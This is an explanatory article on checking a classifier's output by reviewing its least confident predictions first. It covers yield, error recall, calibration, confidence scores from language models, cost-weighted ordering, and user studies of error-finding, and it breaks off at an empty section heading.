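# Checking a Classifier's Predictions: Reviewing in Order of Confidence, Learning Where the Model Fails, and Estimating Its Accuracy

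## What a reviewer of classifier output has to do

A classifier is a program that gives each input, such as an email, a photograph or a comment under a video, one label from a fixed list. Spam filters are classifiers, and so are programs that flag abusive comments. Developers usually build a classifier by running a learning algorithm on examples that people have already labelled. The classifier makes mistakes, because the examples may contain errors, be too few, or differ from the inputs it receives in use. Somebody therefore has to check its output, but a classifier labels much faster than a person reads, so a reviewer can usually check only part of it.

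A program that sorts messages by topic is a simple example of a classifier. Groce, Kulesza and colleagues (2014), in *You Are the Only Possible Oracle*, built one that sorted posts from internet discussion groups into cars, motorcycles, computers or religion. They trained it on 120 posts, 30 for each topic, and it then labeled 85% of new posts correctly. For each post, the program estimates the probability of each topic and picks the most probable one. That topic's probability is the classifier's confidence, its estimate of the probability that the label is correct. One version of the interface showed the four probabilities as a pie chart. Four equal slices meant a confidence of 25%, the lowest possible with four topics, and a nearly undivided circle meant a confidence near 100%.

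One of the posts asked what the Mission Aviation Fellowship does. It came from the religion group, but the classifier filed it under computers. This classifier's 15% error rate is ordinary, and many classifiers do worse. In *Careful Judge* (2026), eight hate-speech classifiers mislabelled between 14.5% and 44.7% of the items in a test stream.

### Who can say that a label is right

Anyone who can read digits can check a program that reads them, but in the email example Groce and colleagues use, only the owner of a mailbox can say whether a message is in the right folder. *Where Are My Intelligent Assistant's Mistakes?*, by Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, explains how this job falls to the user alone. An expert writes the learning algorithm, tests it, and runs it on some labelled text to produce a first version of the classifier. That version goes to the user's computer, where it keeps learning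 from what the user does. Each round of learning produces in effect a new program, which the expert is no longer there to test. Their example is Adam, an ethnographer who cuts interview transcripts into segments and assigns each segment to a category. A classifier that has learned Adam's categories could finish the work for him, but his research results may be invalid if it gets them wrong, and he has to check it himself because the categories are his own.

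People also disagree about what the right label is. Gmail's Priority Inbox ranks mail by the probability that the recipient will act on it. *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox*, by Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater, compares three versions on about 160,000 messages that users had marked by hand as important or unimportant. A single model for all users got 45% of them wrong. Adding a personal model for each user reduced the error to 38%, and adding a personal cut-off for "important" reduced it to 31%. So a good part of the shared model's apparent error came from differences between users.

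Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, found a similar spread in content moderation. They asked 37 people to imagine running a YouTube channel and to mark 100 comments each from videos about gun control as "keep" or "remove". For half of the comments, at most 75% of the participants agreed on the label, so a filter that always matched the majority would be wrong on each of those comments for at least a quarter of the people who judged it.

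Users can still make mistakes. Wang and colleagues told their participants to revise earlier labels if their criteria shifted, because earlier research had found that people label inconsistently. In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) assume that the moderator labels every comment correctly, which they call a simplification. They also explain that a classifier may have low confidence because it has seen too little relevant training data or because raters interpret the comment differently, and that more data can fix only the first problem. A reviewer who works through low-confidence items will see both.

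### Three tasks that look like one

Someone checking a classifier may have any of three goals. The first is to find errors, as when the owner of a mailbox looks for misfiled messages to refile. The second is to measure accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, perhaps to decide whether to keep using the program. The third is to learn where the model fails. This means learning the error boundary, which separates the inputs the model gets right from those it gets wrong. Kulesza and colleagues have this goal in mind when they ask in what circumstances a user should rely on an assistant. A user who knows that the program handles messages about cars well and short messages badly can leave the messages about cars to the program and read the short ones.

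A method can do one of these jobs well and another badly. A search for likely errors gives a poor estimate of accuracy, because it finds errors at far above their normal rate. A random sample gives a fair estimate of accuracy but finds few errors, because most of the predictions in it are correct. A search that finds many errors may still reveal little about where the model fails, because it can keep finding the same kind of mistake.

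The conflict is large in practice. In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 15 ways of choosing which inputs a person should label, using images, text and Android apps. They gave each method budgets of 50 to 200 items, 125 on average. Across 22 classification settings, the best method for finding errors found about 105, compared with about 59 for choosing the inputs on which the model was least certain and about 16 for random choice. The best method looks for inputs that resemble the training examples of another label more than those of the label the model chose.

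Zhang and colleagues then estimated accuracy from each selected set and compared the estimate with the true accuracy. The estimate was off by about 2 percentage points with random selection, 36 with the uncertainty method and 73 with the best error-finder. One of their models, which classified handwritten digits, was 98.7% accurate, but its accuracy on the error-finder's selection was about 48%. The error-finder did its job of finding errors well, so its selection was not a representative sample.

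User corrections can mislead in the same way. When Aberdeen and colleagues judged Priority Inbox by what a control group of users did with their mail, it was wrong about 20% of the time. On mail that users had marked by hand, even the best version was wrong 31% of the time. The two figures use different definitions of "important", so they are not strictly comparable. But the main reason to distrust the second as a measure of accuracy is that, as Aberdeen and colleagues note, people mostly mark a message when the program has got it wrong.

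A reviewer can reduce the conflict between finding errors and estimating accuracy. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) describes a tester who must choose between a sample that exposes failures but is not representative and a representative one that exposes few. Its method, DeepEST, deliberately over-samples likely errors and then corrects the accuracy estimate for the over-sampling. In the paper's experiments, DeepEST found 5 to 30 times as many errors as existing sampling methods, and its estimates were about as precise. Zhang and colleagues later found DeepEST's estimates off by 23 points on classifiers. However, they describe calculating accuracy directly from the selected items, which would leave out the correction the method depends on.

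A reviewer can find many errors without learning much about where the model fails. Zhang and colleagues sorted the errors that each method found into clusters of similar inputs. For one classifier that labeled film reviews as positive or negative, the method that found the most errors found 123, nearly every item it chose, but they fell into only 2 clusters. A method that mixed uncertain inputs with a random draw of unfamiliar ones found about 35 errors in 7 or 8 clusters. The clusters seem to mark separate faults. When Zhang and colleagues retrained film-review models on most of one cluster, accuracy rose by 79 points on the rest of that cluster and by 16 on the others.

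Even a full list of such clusters would not show the reviewer the error boundary, because it leaves out the predictions the model got right. Twenty misfiled short messages are a serious problem if the mailbox holds 25 short messages, but a trivial one if it holds 2,000. The reviewer also has to see some correct predictions to learn where the model can be left alone.

Repairing the classifier is also a separate job, although checking its predictions helps. In an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues, people checked about 55 messages in ten minutes, and using their verdicts as training data raised accuracy by 3%. In another study, which they cite for contrast, people spent ten minutes naming words that go with each topic, and accuracy rose by 5%.

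### A running example

Suppose a classifier has labeled 10,000 messages by topic, and their owner divides them into three bands by the classifier's confidence. The figures are invented.

| Confidence band | Messages | Average confidence | Accuracy | Errors | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7,000 | 98% | 98% | 140 | 14% |
| Middle | 2,000 | 80% | 80% | 400 | 40% |
| Low | 1,000 | 54% | 54% | 460 | 46% |
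| All | 10,000 | 90% | 90% | 1,000 | 100% |

At first, the owner knows only the number of messages and the average confidence in each band, and has to check messages to fill in the other columns. The least confident tenth of the messages contains nearly half of the errors, so people start checking there. But the high band still contains 140 errors, one in every 50 messages, and the scores don't distinguish these high-confidence errors from the band's 6,860 correct labels.

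A confidence band can also contain different kinds of message. A low band may mix short notes, posts that straddle two topics, and posts about subjects absent from the training data. The owner can use the low band's 54% accuracy to judge how far to trust a score, but not to find out what the hard messages have in common.

### Yield, error recall and calibrated scores

The number of predictions that people can check is the review budget. Two figures describe what a review gets out of it. Yield is the share of checked predictions that turn out to be wrong. Groce and colleagues use the word "efficiency" for it, and Kivlichan and colleagues "review efficiency". Error recall is the share of all the classifier's errors that the review finds. The number of errors found is on top in both fractions, and only the bottom differs:

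yield = errors found ÷ predictions checked

error recall = errors found ÷ all errors

If the owner checks 500 messages drawn at random from the low band, about 230 will be wrong. The yield is 46% and the error recall 23%. If the owner checks the whole of the low and middle bands, 3,000 messages, the review finds 860 errors. Yield has dropped to 29% and error recall has risen to 86%. Checking all 10,000 gives the extreme case, a yield of 10% and an error recall of 100%. (Checking exactly the low band gives 46% for both, but only because the number of checks happens to equal the number of errors.)

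The owner can calculate the yield immediately by counting. But error recall depends on the total number of errors, including those in messages nobody has read, so a reviewer cannot know it without estimating the classifier's accuracy.

Yield also fixes how much a review improves the final result. Kivlichan and colleagues write this as

accuracy after review = accuracy before + *α* × yield

where *α* is the share of all predictions that people check. The reasoning is short. Of *n* predictions, people check *αn*, and a fraction of those equal to the yield were wrong and are now right, so the number of correct labels goes up by *αn* × yield; dividing by *n* gives the formula. For the 500 low-band messages it gives 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.46, or 92.3%. For the 3,000 it gives 98.6%. Both results assume that the owner spots every error among the checked messages and never "corrects" a label that was right.

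Calibration is a property of the scores, whether or not anyone reviews the predictions. Scores are calibrated if they match observed accuracy, so that, for example, predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. In the running example, the average confidence in each band equals the band's accuracy, so the scores are calibrated band by band.

A classifier's calibration does not determine how useful its scores are for finding errors. Suppose the same classifier reported 0.99 for every message in the high band, 0.95 for the middle and 0.90 for the low. The scores would be far too high, and an owner who believed them would expect 270 errors where there are 1,000. But the messages would stay in the same order, so a review that began with the lowest band would find the same errors at the same yield. Now suppose the classifier reported 0.90 for every message. Over the whole set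 it would be right exactly as often as it claimed, but the scores would not help a reviewer decide what to read first.

Kivlichan and colleagues found a milder form of this with real models. They scored classifiers of toxic comments on the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, where lower is better. They also measured how well each model's uncertainty picked out its errors, using a summary of yield against error recall at every cut-off, where higher is better. On comments from Wikipedia discussions, two of the models had quite different Brier scores, 0.038 and 0.062, but picked out errors almost equally well, scoring 0.385 and 0.389 respectively. The researchers' explanation is that a review uses confidence only to rank predictions, and the Brier score measures ranking only indirectly.

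Calibrated scores let the owner estimate the number of errors in each band before reading any messages. The 1,000 messages in the low band have an average calibrated score of 0.54, so the owner can expect about 460 errors there. The estimate is only as good as the scores, and Groce and colleagues caution that even a highly accurate classifier may have poorly calibrated scores.

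## Ordering the queue by confidence

Suppose the owner of the 10,000 messages has a review budget of 1,000. Confidence-ordered review spends it like this:

1. Run the classifier on every message and save its confidence along with each label.
2. Sort the messages by confidence, lowest first.
3. Check messages from the top of the list, correcting wrong labels, until the budget runs out.
4. Keep the classifier's labels for the rest.

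A perfect reviewer, who spots every error and never changes a correct label, finds all 460 errors in the low band, the 1,000 messages with the lowest confidence. The same reviewer would find about 100 errors in a random 1,000 messages. After the corrections, 9,460 of the 10,000 labels are right with the queue (94.6%), compared with about 9,100 with the random sample (91%). Real reviewers miss some errors, as the experiments in the next section show.

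The scores take almost no extra computation, because most classifiers already compute a confidence when choosing a label. Groce and colleagues suggest sorting only a random subset of a very large collection. An owner who retrains the classifier halfway through should score and sort the remaining messages again.

The method works even when errors are rare. Groce and colleagues tested a news-story classifier that got only 3.5% of stories wrong. In small batches of 5 to 25 stories from the front of the queue, 63% were misclassified. However, the queue puts high-confidence errors last, where the reviewer may never reach them.

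### Which score to sort by

A classifier with several classes gives each class a probability. Write *p*₁ for the highest and *p*₂ for the second highest. *D-CALM* (2023), a paper on choosing training examples, lists three common scores:

highest class probability = *p*₁ (check the lowest first)

margin = *p*₁ − *p*₂ (check the smallest first)

entropy = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ, summed over all classes *k* (check the largest first)

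So far, this section has used the highest class probability as the confidence. *Active Learning in Physics* (2023) points out that this ignores how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. The margin is the highest probability minus the second highest. The entropy depends on the probabilities of all the classes and is largest when they are equal.

The three can disagree. *Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that sorts peer reviews of scientific papers into three classes: written by a person, written by a person and polished by a language model, and written entirely by AI. The paper gives the example of a review with probabilities of 0.51 for AI, 0.48 for a person and 0.01 for polished. This is review A in the table, and the other two reviews are invented.

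| Review | Class probabilities | Highest probability | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51, 0.48, 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.47, 0.43, 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.55, 0.23, 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 1.00 |

A reviewer who sorts by highest probability starts with B, one who sorts by margin starts with A, and one who sorts by entropy starts with C.

To find errors, there is a case for reviewing predictions in ascending order of *p*₁, the model's highest class probability. If the probabilities are correct, the chance that a label is wrong is exactly 1 − *p*₁, so this order puts the likeliest errors first, and no other order based on the same probabilities finds more errors on average. Margin and entropy can do better only where the probabilities are wrong.

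In practice, the choice of score hardly matters. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, trained 100 models on each of four tasks and sorted the test items by each of these scores and by a fourth, the Gini score (1 − Σ *p*ₖ²). They measured the share of errors found so far, averaged over the whole queue, which is 50% for a random order. All four scores gave between 86.0% and 86.4% on pictures of clothing, between 70.5% and 71.0% on small colour photographs, and 73.52% on film reviews. The film review results were identical because there were only two classes, so *p*₂ is always 1 − *p*₁ and all four scores produce the same order.

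Existing methods designed for ordering test items don't reliably beat these simple scores. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) compared many methods in 18 settings with images and text. The simple scores had average ranks between 5.8 and 8.3, where lower is better, and the existing specialised methods between 5.8 and 10.7. The paper's new method beat the highest class probability in all 18 settings, by 5.8% on average. Zhang and colleagues' best error-finder beat the uncertainty method by far more, perhaps partly because they counted errors only among the first items checked, whereas an average over the whole queue gives little weight to its front.

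### Ranking and calibration

Inflating the scores, or applying any other increasing function such as squaring to all of them, doesn't change the order of the queue as long as the items keep the same ranking. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) show this for selective classifiers, which withhold their least confident answers, in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* Their results also apply to a review queue, because a reviewer would read items in the same order in which a selective classifier withholds them.

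Temperature scaling, the most widely used way of calibrating a neural network, is almost a rescaling of this kind. The network computes a raw number for each class, and temperature scaling divides all these numbers by one constant before they are converted into probabilities. This can change the order of the items only when there are three or more classes, because the effect on an item's highest probability then depends on how the rest of its probability is spread. Dividing by 2 lowers the highest probability of review A from 0.51 to 0.47 and that of review C from 0.55 to 0.44, so C moves ahead of A in the queue.

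Such swaps make little difference. Rabanser and Papernot tried temperature scaling on three networks that sort photographs into 100 classes. It made the scores much better calibrated but barely changed how far the order was from perfect. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks brought the order closest to perfect, because it adds information that one network's scores do not contain.

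Rescaling the scores class by class can change the queue a good deal. Suppose messages filed under cars with a score of 0.80 belong there 70% of the time, and messages filed under religion with a score of 0.75 belong there 90% of the time. The raw scores put the religion message first. Once the owner corrects the scores topic by topic, the cars message comes first because it is more likely to be misfiled.

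That works if the owner knows each topic's accuracy well, but in practice the corrections come from limited data. Rabanser and Papernot cite experiments by Le-Coz and colleagues (2024) in which two class-by-class methods and histogram binning consistently made the ordering worse. Histogram binning replaces all the scores in a range with a single value, which removes the order within that range.

Rabanser and Papernot also describe a way to test whether a queue's order could be improved. The owner trains a second model to predict whether the classifier will be right on a given input. If the second model's predictions identify errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the owner could sort the queue by those predictions instead.

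### Confidence and the probability of one class

Document search and medical triage also sort items by a classifier's probabilities, but they use the probability of one particular class. A search system starts with the documents most likely to be relevant, and a triage system starts with the scans most likely to show a disease. The people who read these lists are looking for relevant documents or sick patients, not for the classifier's errors.

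A scan with a 0.98 probability of disease is therefore at the top of the triage list but near the end of a confidence-ordered queue, because the classifier is almost certainly right about it. A scan at 0.50 is somewhere down the triage list but at the top of the queue. A scan at 0.02 is near the end of both.

With two classes, if *s* is the probability of disease, the classifier's confidence in its label is the larger of *s* and 1 − *s*. An owner who sorts by *s* instead, lowest first, will use the review budget on the cases the classifier most confidently labeled healthy.

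With language models, it is easy to confuse confidence in the chosen answer with the probability of "yes". Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, note that a model asked for its confidence gives a figure for the answer it chose, so a "no" with a confidence of 0.95 means a probability of 0.05 for "yes". They think language models' confidence has a bad reputation partly because some studies evaluated one figure when the task called for the other.

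### Scores from a language model

A large language model can also work as a classifier if its prompt describes the categories. It replies with a label but no class probabilities, so the owner has to get a confidence score another way. There are three common methods.

Token probabilities come from inside the language model, which writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. The score is the probability of the token that names the label. If the name takes several tokens, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) uses the geometric mean of their probabilities, so that a long name does not lower the score. The paper also warns that the score must use the probability of the answer the model gave, not that of the reference answer, which can be different.

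Stated confidence is simpler. The owner asks the model for a number, usually from 0 to 100, along with the label. For repeated sampling, the owner asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the replies, and uses the share of replies that agree as the score.

*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compares these methods on four tasks. Two classify the sentiment of film reviews, one classifies questions by topic, and one judges whether a product matches a search. The table gives the paper's averages for Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025. The last column is the accuracy of the labels that remain after removing the least confident items, averaged over every possible share removed.

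| Score | Items on the five most common values | Cost relative to a bare label | Average accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0% | 1.0× | 0.652 |
| Agreement among four replies | 100% | 4.0× | 0.683 |
| Stated confidence | 92% | 1.7× | 0.713 |
| Token probability of the label | 0% | 1.0× | 0.723 |
| Stated confidence, averaged over four replies | 45% | 6.8× | 0.734 |
| Stated confidence, weighted by token probabilities | 1% | 1.7× | 0.736 |

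The last row is the method Merdjanovska and colleagues propose. Suppose the model writes "95". For the first digit it gave 9 a probability of 0.8 and 8 a probability of 0.2, and for the second digit it gave 5 a probability of 0.7 and 0 a probability of 0.3. The average first digit is 8.8 and the average second digit is 3.5, so the score is 10 × 8.8 + 3.5 = 91.5. This takes no more computation than asking for the number, but it needs the token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. They weren't available for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Merdjanovska and colleagues also tested. Among the methods they could use with it, averaging the stated confidence over four replies did best (0.790), and agreement among replies again did worst (0.703).

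The main trouble with stated confidence is ties. On one set of 872 film reviews, Qwen3-32B gave only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95%. Suppose an owner sends the least confident reviews to people and wants the remaining labels to be at least 98% accurate. Sending 23.6% of the reviews leaves 97.9% accuracy, and the next group of tied reviews is so large that the next possible cut-off sends 39.7%. With the weighted score, which took 630 different values, the owner reaches the target by sending 28.1%.

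Sun and colleagues found the same thing on a wider set of models. They tested nine language models on three yes-or-no tasks, which gave 25 usable combinations. The stated confidence separated right from wrong "yes" answers well, but the typical model used only six distinct levels, and typically 58% of the items shared one level. GPT-5-nano gave every item the same confidence, so a queue built on it would be in random order. If 5,800 of the 10,000 messages tied at one score and the budget ran out among them, which ones got read would be random.

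Asking the model for more decimal places in its confidence scores does not help. When Sun and colleagues prompted for three decimal places, the ranking got worse in all six cases they tried, and in one their measure of ranking fell from 0.94 to 0.58. They conclude that the extra digits are noise. Token probabilities gave finer scores on the two models that provided them, but between 65% and 94% of the items scored above 0.99, so rounding the scores before sorting brings the ties back.

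Asking more questions breaks the ties. Sun and colleagues asked the model ten questions about each item and combined the answers with weights learned from labelled examples. This took ten times as many calls and raised the typical number of levels from 6 to 228, but it did not reliably improve the order of the items. The combined score gave a better overall trade-off between errors and items handled automatically in 10 of the 25 combinations, and plain stated confidence did in 12. The gains were mostly for weaker models, with accuracy below about 85%. For a strong model, it might be better to keep the stated confidence and use a second score only to order the tied items.

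Ties can also mislead anyone who compares scores. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that agreement among replies ranked first of five methods if they drew straight lines between the few possible cut-offs, and last if they drew steps. They argue for steps because a program with a fixed cut-off has to treat tied items alike. But a person working down a list can stop in the middle of a tie. If the tied items are in random order, the expected number of errors found rises in proportion to the share of tied items read, so straight lines are correct for a count of errors found.

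### Judging a queue before using it

An owner can try out a queue on examples whose right labels are already known. In the running example, a random sample of 500 messages would contain about 50 errors. The owner sorts the sample by confidence and counts the errors in the first 50 messages, which should come to about 23. That is an error recall of 46% for a budget of one tenth. (Counts this small vary a lot by chance, a problem that the section on labelled samples takes up.)

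Error recall at one budget doesn't measure how the queue performs at other budgets, so it helps to track the remaining error as the review goes on and compare it with the remaining error under two other orders. A random order shows what the reviewer would achieve without any scores. A perfect order, with every error at the front, shows the best result any queue could achieve. The table gives the percentage of labels still wrong in the running example, assuming a perfect reviewer who reads the messages within each band in random order.

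| Messages checked | Ordered by confidence | Random order | Perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 500 | 7.7% | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.4% | 9.0% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 3.4% | 8.0% | 0% |
| 3,000 | 1.4% | 7.0% | 0% |
| 6,500 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 0% |

Checking the first 3,000 messages removes 860 errors, and checking the next 3,500 removes only 70. When to stop depends on how much each check costs.

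Researchers often summarize the whole curve with one number. Weiss and Tonella's measure, the share of errors found averaged over the queue, is about 81% here, against 50% for a random order and 95% for a perfect one. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) divides the area under the queue's curve by the area under the perfect order's curve, which gives 0.85 here. Most of that area comes from items beyond the budget, so the paper also computes the ratio for only the first *n* items. For the first 1,000 messages it is 0.46, and an owner with a budget of 1,000 should use that figure.

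Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, evaluated a real queue in this way. FOLIO and MALLS are collections of English sentences paired with translations into first-order logic, a formal notation, and researchers use them to test programs that do this translation. The team read 275 FOLIO items and 100 MALLS items and found that 42.5% and 42% of the translations, respectively, were wrong. They then gave the same items to language models, which judged each translation right, wrong or uncertain and proposed replacements for those they judged wrong or uncertain.

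The verdicts set the order of the queue. Replies that a program could not parse came first, followed by uncertain items, those judged wrong and finally those judged right. Averaged over three models and three collections, the resulting translations were correct for 28% of uncertain items, 51% of those judged wrong and 93% of those judged right. A simulated perfect reviewer then worked through the queue. With the best model, Gemma 4 31B, FOLIO reached 90% accuracy after the reviewer had read 20% of the items, and MALLS after 5%. A reviewer who reads the original translations in random order has to read 76% of the items to reach 90%.

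Sorting alone cannot explain that gain. In MALLS, 58% of the original translations were right, so even with every error sorted to the front, a reviewer would have to correct 32% of the items to reach 90%. This reviewer read only 5%. Most of the gain on MALLS therefore came from the model's replacements, which had already fixed many errors before the review.

The study's second baseline is a fairer comparison for the queue. For this baseline, the model translated every sentence from scratch, and the reviewer read the translations in random order. The reviewer had to read 61% of the items on FOLIO and 29% on MALLS to reach 90%, so the queue still saved a lot of reading. Sorting by sentence or formula length also put errors earlier in the order, but much less than sorting by the verdicts did.

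The queue had only four levels, which suggests that ties do little harm when the levels differ this much in accuracy. But Brunello and colleagues chose the order of the verdicts after measuring each verdict's accuracy on the same collections, and they advise checking the order on a small labelled set before using it with a new model or new data. The replacements also introduced errors into up to 5% of the items in a third collection, whose translations were all correct to begin with.

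### When some errors cost more

So far every error has counted the same, which Groce and colleagues also assume for simplicity. This assumption is often wrong. Duarte and colleagues consider it worse to tell people that an honest reviewer's work came from a machine than to miss a machine-written review. Their remedy is to send every review with a confidence below 0.80 to a person. The classifier still handles 79% of all reviews and gets 94.7% of those right. But this cut-off treats an uncertain "machine-written" label the same as an uncertain "human-written" one.

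To take costs into account, the owner can sort by the expected cost of leaving a label unchecked, highest first:

expected cost = Σ *p*ₖ × *C*ₖ

Here *p*ₖ is the probability that the true class is *k*, and *C*ₖ is the cost of the classifier's chosen label when the true class is *k*, which is zero if the label is correct. If every error costs 1, the sum is 1 − *p*₁, and the queue is in the ordinary order of confidence.

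Suppose a false accusation has a loss of 10 and a missed AI review has a loss of 1. The classifier labels one review as AI-written with a confidence of 0.90, so leaving it unchecked has an expected loss of 0.10 × 10 = 1.0. It labels another as written by a person with a confidence of 0.60 and puts the remaining 0.40 on AI, so leaving that one unchecked has an expected loss of 0.40 × 1 = 0.4. The person checking should read the review labeled AI-written first, even though the classifier is more confident about it.

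Calibration matters here because the expected cost depends on the size of each probability, not only its rank. If labels with a score of 0.90 are right 97% of the time, the accusation's expected cost is 0.3 and it drops to second place. An increasing rescaling of the scores doesn't change the ordinary queue but can reorder this one, so the owner should calibrate the scores before applying the costs. The costs are the owner's judgement, and changing them can also change the order. If a false accusation costs only 3 times as much as a missed AI review, the accusation's expected cost is 0.3 even with a probability of 0.90, and the doubtful acquittal goes first.

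## Whether people find more errors in an ordered queue

Every gain calculated so far assumes a reviewer who works down the queue from the top and judges every label correctly. Real reviewers skip around, run out of time and get some labels wrong. Groce and colleagues tested the queue with a program that always knew the right label and with 48 people. Confidence order exposed the most errors in both tests, but its lead was much smaller with people. Kulesza and colleagues had already published the experiment with people in 2011, and Groce and colleagues added the large simulations in 2014.

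### A simulated reviewer who is always right

The simulations used three collections of text with known labels: 11,293 posts from 20 internet discussion groups, 5,485 Reuters news stories on eight subjects, and 3,672 emails that one user at the energy company Enron kept in 25 folders. On each collection, Groce and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each word, and a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates the classes. They trained each on between 100 and 2,000 examples, 20 times at each size, so some of the classifiers were poor and others good. They put the remaining items in order, took the first 5 to 25, and counted the classifier's wrong labels.

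Three of the orders were meant for actual use. One starts with the lowest-confidence predictions, another with the items whose wording least resembles the training examples, and the third with the items that contain the fewest of the 20 words most useful for telling the classes apart. All three found significantly more errors than random picks in all six set-ups. Confidence order found the most in five. In the sixth, naive Bayes on the Enron emails, starting with the items least like the training examples found more errors than confidence order did.

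As the classifiers improved, the share of errors among predictions reviewed in order of confidence hardly fell, so the advantage over random picks grew. With the news-story classifier from the previous section, 63% of the predictions reviewed from the queue were errors, 18 times the share that random picks would give.

Groce and colleagues also simulated two orders that a person might choose without guidance. One starts with the most typical items of each class, and the other starts with items full of the words that the classifier relies on. Neither usually beat random picks, and sometimes they did significantly worse, because even a poor classifier gets typical items with familiar keywords right. Someone who spot-checks a mail filter on a few obvious messages will therefore see mostly correct labels and may trust the filter too much.

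A high yield is less useful if many items at the front of the queue show the same mistake. To check for this, the researchers kept only the top-ranked item from each group of similar items and reran the simulations. The yield of the two best orders fell moderately at worst. Zhang and colleagues' best error-finder did much worse in this respect on film reviews, but it used a different method and picked about five times as many items.

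The simulations tested only the front of the queue, at most 25 items out of several thousand. Even within that range, yield fell slightly between 5 and 25 items for the two best orders. A reviewer who reads a quarter of a collection will go far beyond the items that gave the 63% yield.

### Forty-eight people with ten minutes per task

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 48 people through a university, none of whom had taken computer science beyond an introductory course. They used the four-topic classifier from the first section, which was 85% accurate. Participants spent ten minutes on each of four versions of the program, with a different set of 200 messages each time. Every set contained 30 wrong labels. The researchers varied the order of the versions so that practice would not favour any one of them.

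Three of the versions showed a green square beside each message, in a stronger green if the label was more likely to be wrong. To give the reason, the square contained a pie chart of the four probabilities, a fishbowl that was fuller the less the message resembled the training messages, or the number of informative words in the message. People could sort the list by this column, but the program did not sort it for them, and they could check any message they liked, so the experiment tested advice about the order, not a fixed queue. An early prototype had re-sorted the list after each check, and messages vanished from the screen. The fourth version, the control, had no green squares, but people could still sort the list by its other columns and mark labels right or wrong.

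| Cue | Errors found (of 30) | Error recall | Rated help in finding mistakes (of 7) | Rated own success (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 12.2 | 41% | 5.3 | 13.4 |
| Unlike the training messages | 10.3 | 34% | 5.0 | 13.3 |
| Few informative words | 10.0 | 33% | 4.6 | 14.0 |
| None | 6.5 | 22% | 2.9 | 11.4 |

People found significantly more errors with each cue than in the control version (p < 0.001). Kulesza and colleagues report no test of one cue against another, so the evidence that confidence is the best cue is weaker than the evidence that having a cue helps. Participants felt slightly more successful with the word count than with the confidence chart, although they found fewer errors with the word count.

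Participants checked an average of about 55 messages per session, or 27.5% of the total. Those with the confidence cue found 12.2 errors, and those without any cue found 6.5. A perfect reviewer who checked 55 messages at random would find about 8. In the running example, a perfect reviewer who reads 27.5% of the messages in order of confidence finds 810 of the 1,000 errors, or 81%, which is twice the 41% found by participants with the cue. The comparison is loose because the example's classifier is invented and somewhat more accurate.

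The gain over random checking was smaller in the user study than in the simulations, partly because the study's set had only 30 errors. Even with a perfect order, at most 55% of 55 checks could find an error, which is about 3.6 times the rate for random checking. The simulations drew a few items from thousands, so in practice they had no such limit.

The published averages give a rough account of the errors that people missed. In a typical session with a cue, participants found about 11 of the 30 errors, read and approved another three or four, and never checked the messages containing the remaining 15 or so. Misjudged labels therefore explain only a small part of the missed errors. The rest resulted from how many messages people checked in ten minutes and which ones they picked.

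### The checks that the program added

In the versions with cues, when a participant marked a label right or wrong, the program also copied the verdict to every very similar message with the same predicted topic. Kulesza and colleagues call these copies inferred tests. A coverage bar showed how many messages had a verdict from either the person or the program. On average, 55 checks by a person covered 117 of the 200 messages. When the researchers later applied the same checks to a set of 1,448 messages, the checks covered 623.

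A message's true topic was the discussion group its author had sent it to. The copied approvals agreed with the true topic 92% of the time, the same rate as the participants' own approvals, but the copied rejections agreed with it only 19% of the time.

Without copying, the program could have approved every label and been correct 85% of the time, because the classifier was right on 85% of the messages. Copying added 7 points to that. Since 15% of the labels were wrong, rejecting labels at random would have been right about 15% of the time, nearly as often as the copied rejections.

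The bad rejections did little harm. There were about seven per session, so people had to check five or six correct messages unnecessarily. Kulesza and colleagues conclude that the copied approvals were accurate enough for people to skip those messages when looking for errors. But each session had about 55 copied approvals, and 8% were wrong, so a participant who skipped them would miss about four of the 30 errors.

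### What helped the participants

The experiment tested several features together. The versions with cues had the green squares, a column to sort by, the copied verdicts and the coverage bar that counted them, while the control had no cues or copied verdicts. Some of the gain may have come from the grey tick marks, which showed which messages people could leave alone. The study had no version with only a list sorted by confidence, which would have isolated the effect of the queue.

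The three cued versions differed only in the cue, so they allow a narrower comparison. The number of errors found rose from 10.0 with the worst cue to 12.2 with the best. The gap between the worst cue and no cue was larger, at 3.5 errors, but any feature in the bundle could have caused it.

The setting was also artificial. Nearly all the participants were students, and the mail was not their own. The messages dated from 1994, and some participants may not have recognised the people and products in them. People might try harder with their own mail, or give up sooner without a researcher watching. Even with the best cue, the participants missed more than half of the errors.

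### Finding a vision model's mistakes in video

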